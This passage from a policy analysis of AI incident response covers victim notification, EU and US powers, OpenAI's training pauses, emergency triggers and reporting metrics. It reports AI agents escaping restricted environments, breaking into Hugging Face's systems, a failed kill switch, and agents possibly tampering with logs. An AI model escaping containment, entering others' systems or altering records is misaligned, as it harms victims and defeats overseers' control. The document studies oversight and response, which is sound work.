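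The plan's weakness is that the second stage may never happen. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June, is meant to avoid this by defining the whole range of terms, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, while starting with voluntary reports. The law could also set a date for reviewing its scope. Security reporting is the part most likely to pass soon, so starting there seems sensible as long as patients and benefit claimants have somewhere else to complain in the meantime.

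### Telling and helping victims

In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (December 3, 2026), Parnes argues that the federal guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly fair. The guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties and take reports from outsiders, but it is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. It gives a company that finds somebody else's agent on its servers no right to information or compensation.

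A useful notice would tell the victim when the agent got in, what it read, changed or copied, and which credentials to replace. It would also name an engineer who can answer questions. The developer should delete any stolen data once investigators no longer need it and pay for the clean-up. None of this depends on knowing why the agent acted as it did, so the developer needn't wait for the investigation to explain that.

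Some victims are hard to reach. Anthropic had contacted only two of its first three victims by the time it published, and OpenAI's notice to Australia's government went to a general inbox. A government cyber agency could pass on such messages and confirm they are genuine, since a stranger's email saying "our AI has broken into your systems" looks a lot like a scam. CISA has similarly warned organisations that ransomware attackers had got into their networks.

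Helping individuals often means correcting their records. If a clinic has sent an insurer a record containing an AI scribe's error, the clinic has to correct both copies. The scribe's maker may be the only one who can tell other clinics to look for the same mistake.

### Who can act today

The powers to make these things happen are uneven:

| Step | Who can do it | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
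| Fix the cause | The developer or deployer | The European Commission, for general-purpose models on the EU market; courts, after a lawsuit |
| Check the fix | The developer, or an auditor it hires | The Commission, by evaluating the model |
| Warn other developers | The developer, Forum members and government agencies | In most cases, nobody |
| Tell and help victims | The developer | Data breach laws, mostly against whoever held the data; courts, for compensation |
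| Change a standard | NIST, through voluntary guidance; the Commission, through the EU's code of practice | Legislatures |

Companies also try to shape the rules that follow their own failures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, draws on the Hugging Face breach to propose that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Lawmakers should listen, because OpenAI knows more than anyone about how its agents got out, but they should also notice that the proposal spreads duties across the whole industry and its customers, even though July's earliest failures were inside OpenAI.

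### Stopping a model in an urgent case

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A panel of independent scientists can prompt action by formally alerting the Commission to a specific risk.

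This power works best against a product already in use. It would have been little help in July, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on the market. The Commission might still have demanded changes at OpenAI, but that would have meant evaluating a model it didn't know about. The Act also sets no timetable in hours. The reporting laws in California and New York don't let officials halt a model.

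So far, developers have slowed or paused their own work. OpenAI warned on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing, and slowed work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributed the company's concern to two developments, the evidence of Astra's possible hacking abilities and the Hugging Face breach. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

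The September pause was broader. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, while ChatGPT kept running for the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the dates.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face breach, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | An agent's escape from internet restrictions on September 20 |
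| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | September 20 to October 1 |
| How it ended | The two weeks ran out | OpenAI resumed work under tighter containment |

Detection had improved by September. OpenAI said its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, whereas in July the company took nine days to connect its agents to the breach. It abandoned the training run, which had already penalised such escapes, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. By November, OpenAI said a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

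Both pauses show that a leading developer can stop work without shutting down its products. But they depended on OpenAI's willingness to stop, and no law required anyone else to approve the restart. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind rivals that keep training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that developers may need to slow down as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). OpenAI wants governments to change the incentives and help developers coordinate a slower pace, but as of October it had not published concrete proposals.

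### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A company that has to decide during an incident whether it is an emergency will be tempted to wait for more evidence. The federal guidance calls for companies to write down their responses to defined scenarios in advance and to automate enforcement. The guidance lists incident severity scores as an area for future work, so American companies don't yet have an official common scale. The Institute for Security and Technology has a severity scale for loss of control, and Gomez and colleagues have tested criteria for international escalation, with the mixed results described earlier.

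Public health has a simpler tool for cross-border cases. Under World Health Organization (WHO) rules, a country asks four questions about an unusual outbreak and must notify the WHO within 24 hours if the answer to any two is yes. An AI version might look like this:

| WHO question | AI version | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Is the health impact serious? | Is the harm, or the harm that could follow, serious? | Arguable |
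| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is the system's behaviour unusual or unexpected? | Yes |
| Could it spread to other countries? | Could it affect people or systems in other countries? | Yes |
| Could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? | Could it lead other countries to block the system? | Possible |

Two yeses would have been enough for an alert in July. That low bar suits a phone call between governments, but it would be far too low for shutting down a model. Emergency handling needs stricter triggers, such as these:

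- An agent is running on computers that its developer can't switch off.
- An agent has entered an outsider's systems, and the developer can't confirm that it has stopped.
- A developer can no longer monitor a model that is capable of serious cyberattacks.
- Attacks by AI agents are disrupting essential services in more than one country.

The first three don't require anyone to have been hurt. Each should lead to actions agreed beforehand: stopping the agents, preserving the logs, and calling the governments concerned. The plan should also name the person who can declare the emergency over. Otherwise, a temporary restriction may last simply because nobody wants to be blamed for lifting it.

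A trigger can still fail if the people who receive the alert hesitate. The WHO learned of Guinea's Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but didn't declare an international emergency until August 8. A deadline for the decision would help. So would a duty officer in each country who can be reached at any hour, which the WHO's rules already require for disease. Such an officer could also have received OpenAI's notice to Australia.

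### Whether reporting makes people safer

The public record gives limited evidence that organisations change after an AI incident, though most of the case for incident reporting depends on that assumption. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of the 163 were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or quotes that journalists and regulators had obtained.

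The five official statements promised to learn and improve, but none explained what the organisation had learned or would do differently. One came from Microsoft after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. Another followed a security robot's collision with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre.

Outside pressure seems to matter more than whether anyone knows who is responsible. When Microsoft's AI harmed an organisation instead of ordinary users, the company opened a formal inquiry within a month. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. In New Jersey, fake nude images of high school students led to promises of new state legislation, although nobody had identified who made the images.

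Richards and colleagues caution that the database relies on English-language news and doesn't represent AI harm in general. Companies may also fix faults without announcing it, so the study shows only that the public rarely learns what changed. The data end in March 2025, so they don't include the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, which are far more specific than a promise to improve.

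#### Data breach laws

The best evidence that compulsory disclosure can reduce harm comes from data breach laws. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) studied American state laws that make companies tell people when their personal data has been lost or stolen. States adopted these laws at different times, so the study could compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that didn't yet. It used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and allowed for national trends and lasting differences between states. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

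That is a real but modest gain, and an earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are an imperfect measure, because many victims never complain or don't know how the thief got their details. A breach notice might also prompt more people to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. The study also can't show how much of the gain came from companies tightening security and how much from people protecting themselves.

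The finding applies best to AI incidents in which victims can act on a warning. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, much as a consumer can freeze a credit file. A warning helps less when someone's fake nude image is already circulating. A confidential report to a regulator gives victims nothing to act on and puts less public pressure on the company. The 6.1% finding therefore supports notifying victims more than it supports building a government database.

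#### Hospital reporting

A reporting system may catch only a small share of the harm that occurs. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Together the methods found 393 harmful events, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had caught four. Reviewers who searched the records for clues, such as an order for a drug that reverses an overdose, found 354.

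A larger government study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), had less bleak results. The inspector general of the US health department took cases of harm that doctors had identified in the records of a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, and asked the hospitals for matching incident reports. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured an estimated 14% of the events. In most of the missed cases, staff hadn't thought they should report the event.

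Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events but changed their policies after only five. If 14% of harmful events are reported and one in eight reports leads to a policy change, fewer than 2% of harmful events lead to a policy change.

The first study covered only three hospitals, and the second covered only Medicare patients, most of whom are elderly. Both used records almost 20 years old or older. Some of the harm was unavoidable, so not every event called for a new policy. Neither study tested whether patients would have been worse off without the reporting systems.

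AI developers have one advantage over hospitals because software records much of what an agent does and can search those records for clues. A clinic using an AI scribe is more like a hospital, since someone has to notice the error and think it worth reporting. In both settings, a regulator should compare reports with a random sample of records. A rise in reports could then be good news if the amount of harm found in the sample had stayed the same.

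### Measures for judging a regime

The number of reports is a poor measure of success. These four are better, though each can mislead if read alone:

| Measure | Starting point in the 2026 agent cases | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first act to detection | Three days to at least six months | Finding an old incident makes the average worse |
| Share of incidents first revealed by outsiders | One of eight, by Hugging Face | A low share may mean that outsiders can't see the incidents |
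| Repeat failures after a fix | OpenAI's agents got online after repairs in July, and another did in September | A company can describe each failure as a new kind |
| Recommendations carried out on time | No common list to count from | A company can finish the easy ones first |

The regulator should decide what counts as a repeat. If a company could call the July and September escapes unrelated because the agents took different routes, almost nothing would count as a repeat. Defining the failure as "an agent reached the internet from a restricted environment" would make the September escape a repeat. Recommendations also need weights, so that a company gets less credit for rewriting a training manual than for fixing a broken kill switch.

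Time to detection also leaves out every incident nobody has found, which is a worse flaw. Planting harmless fake incidents in a company's logs would help correct for this. Suppose a regulator planted 50 and the company's monitoring caught 40, or 80%. If the company had also found 20 real incidents, the true number would be about 25, assuming real incidents are as easy to spot as planted ones. They may well be harder to spot, particularly if an agent has tampered with the record, so 25 would be a minimum. The regulator could repeat the exercise each year with new fakes, without telling the staff who read the alerts.
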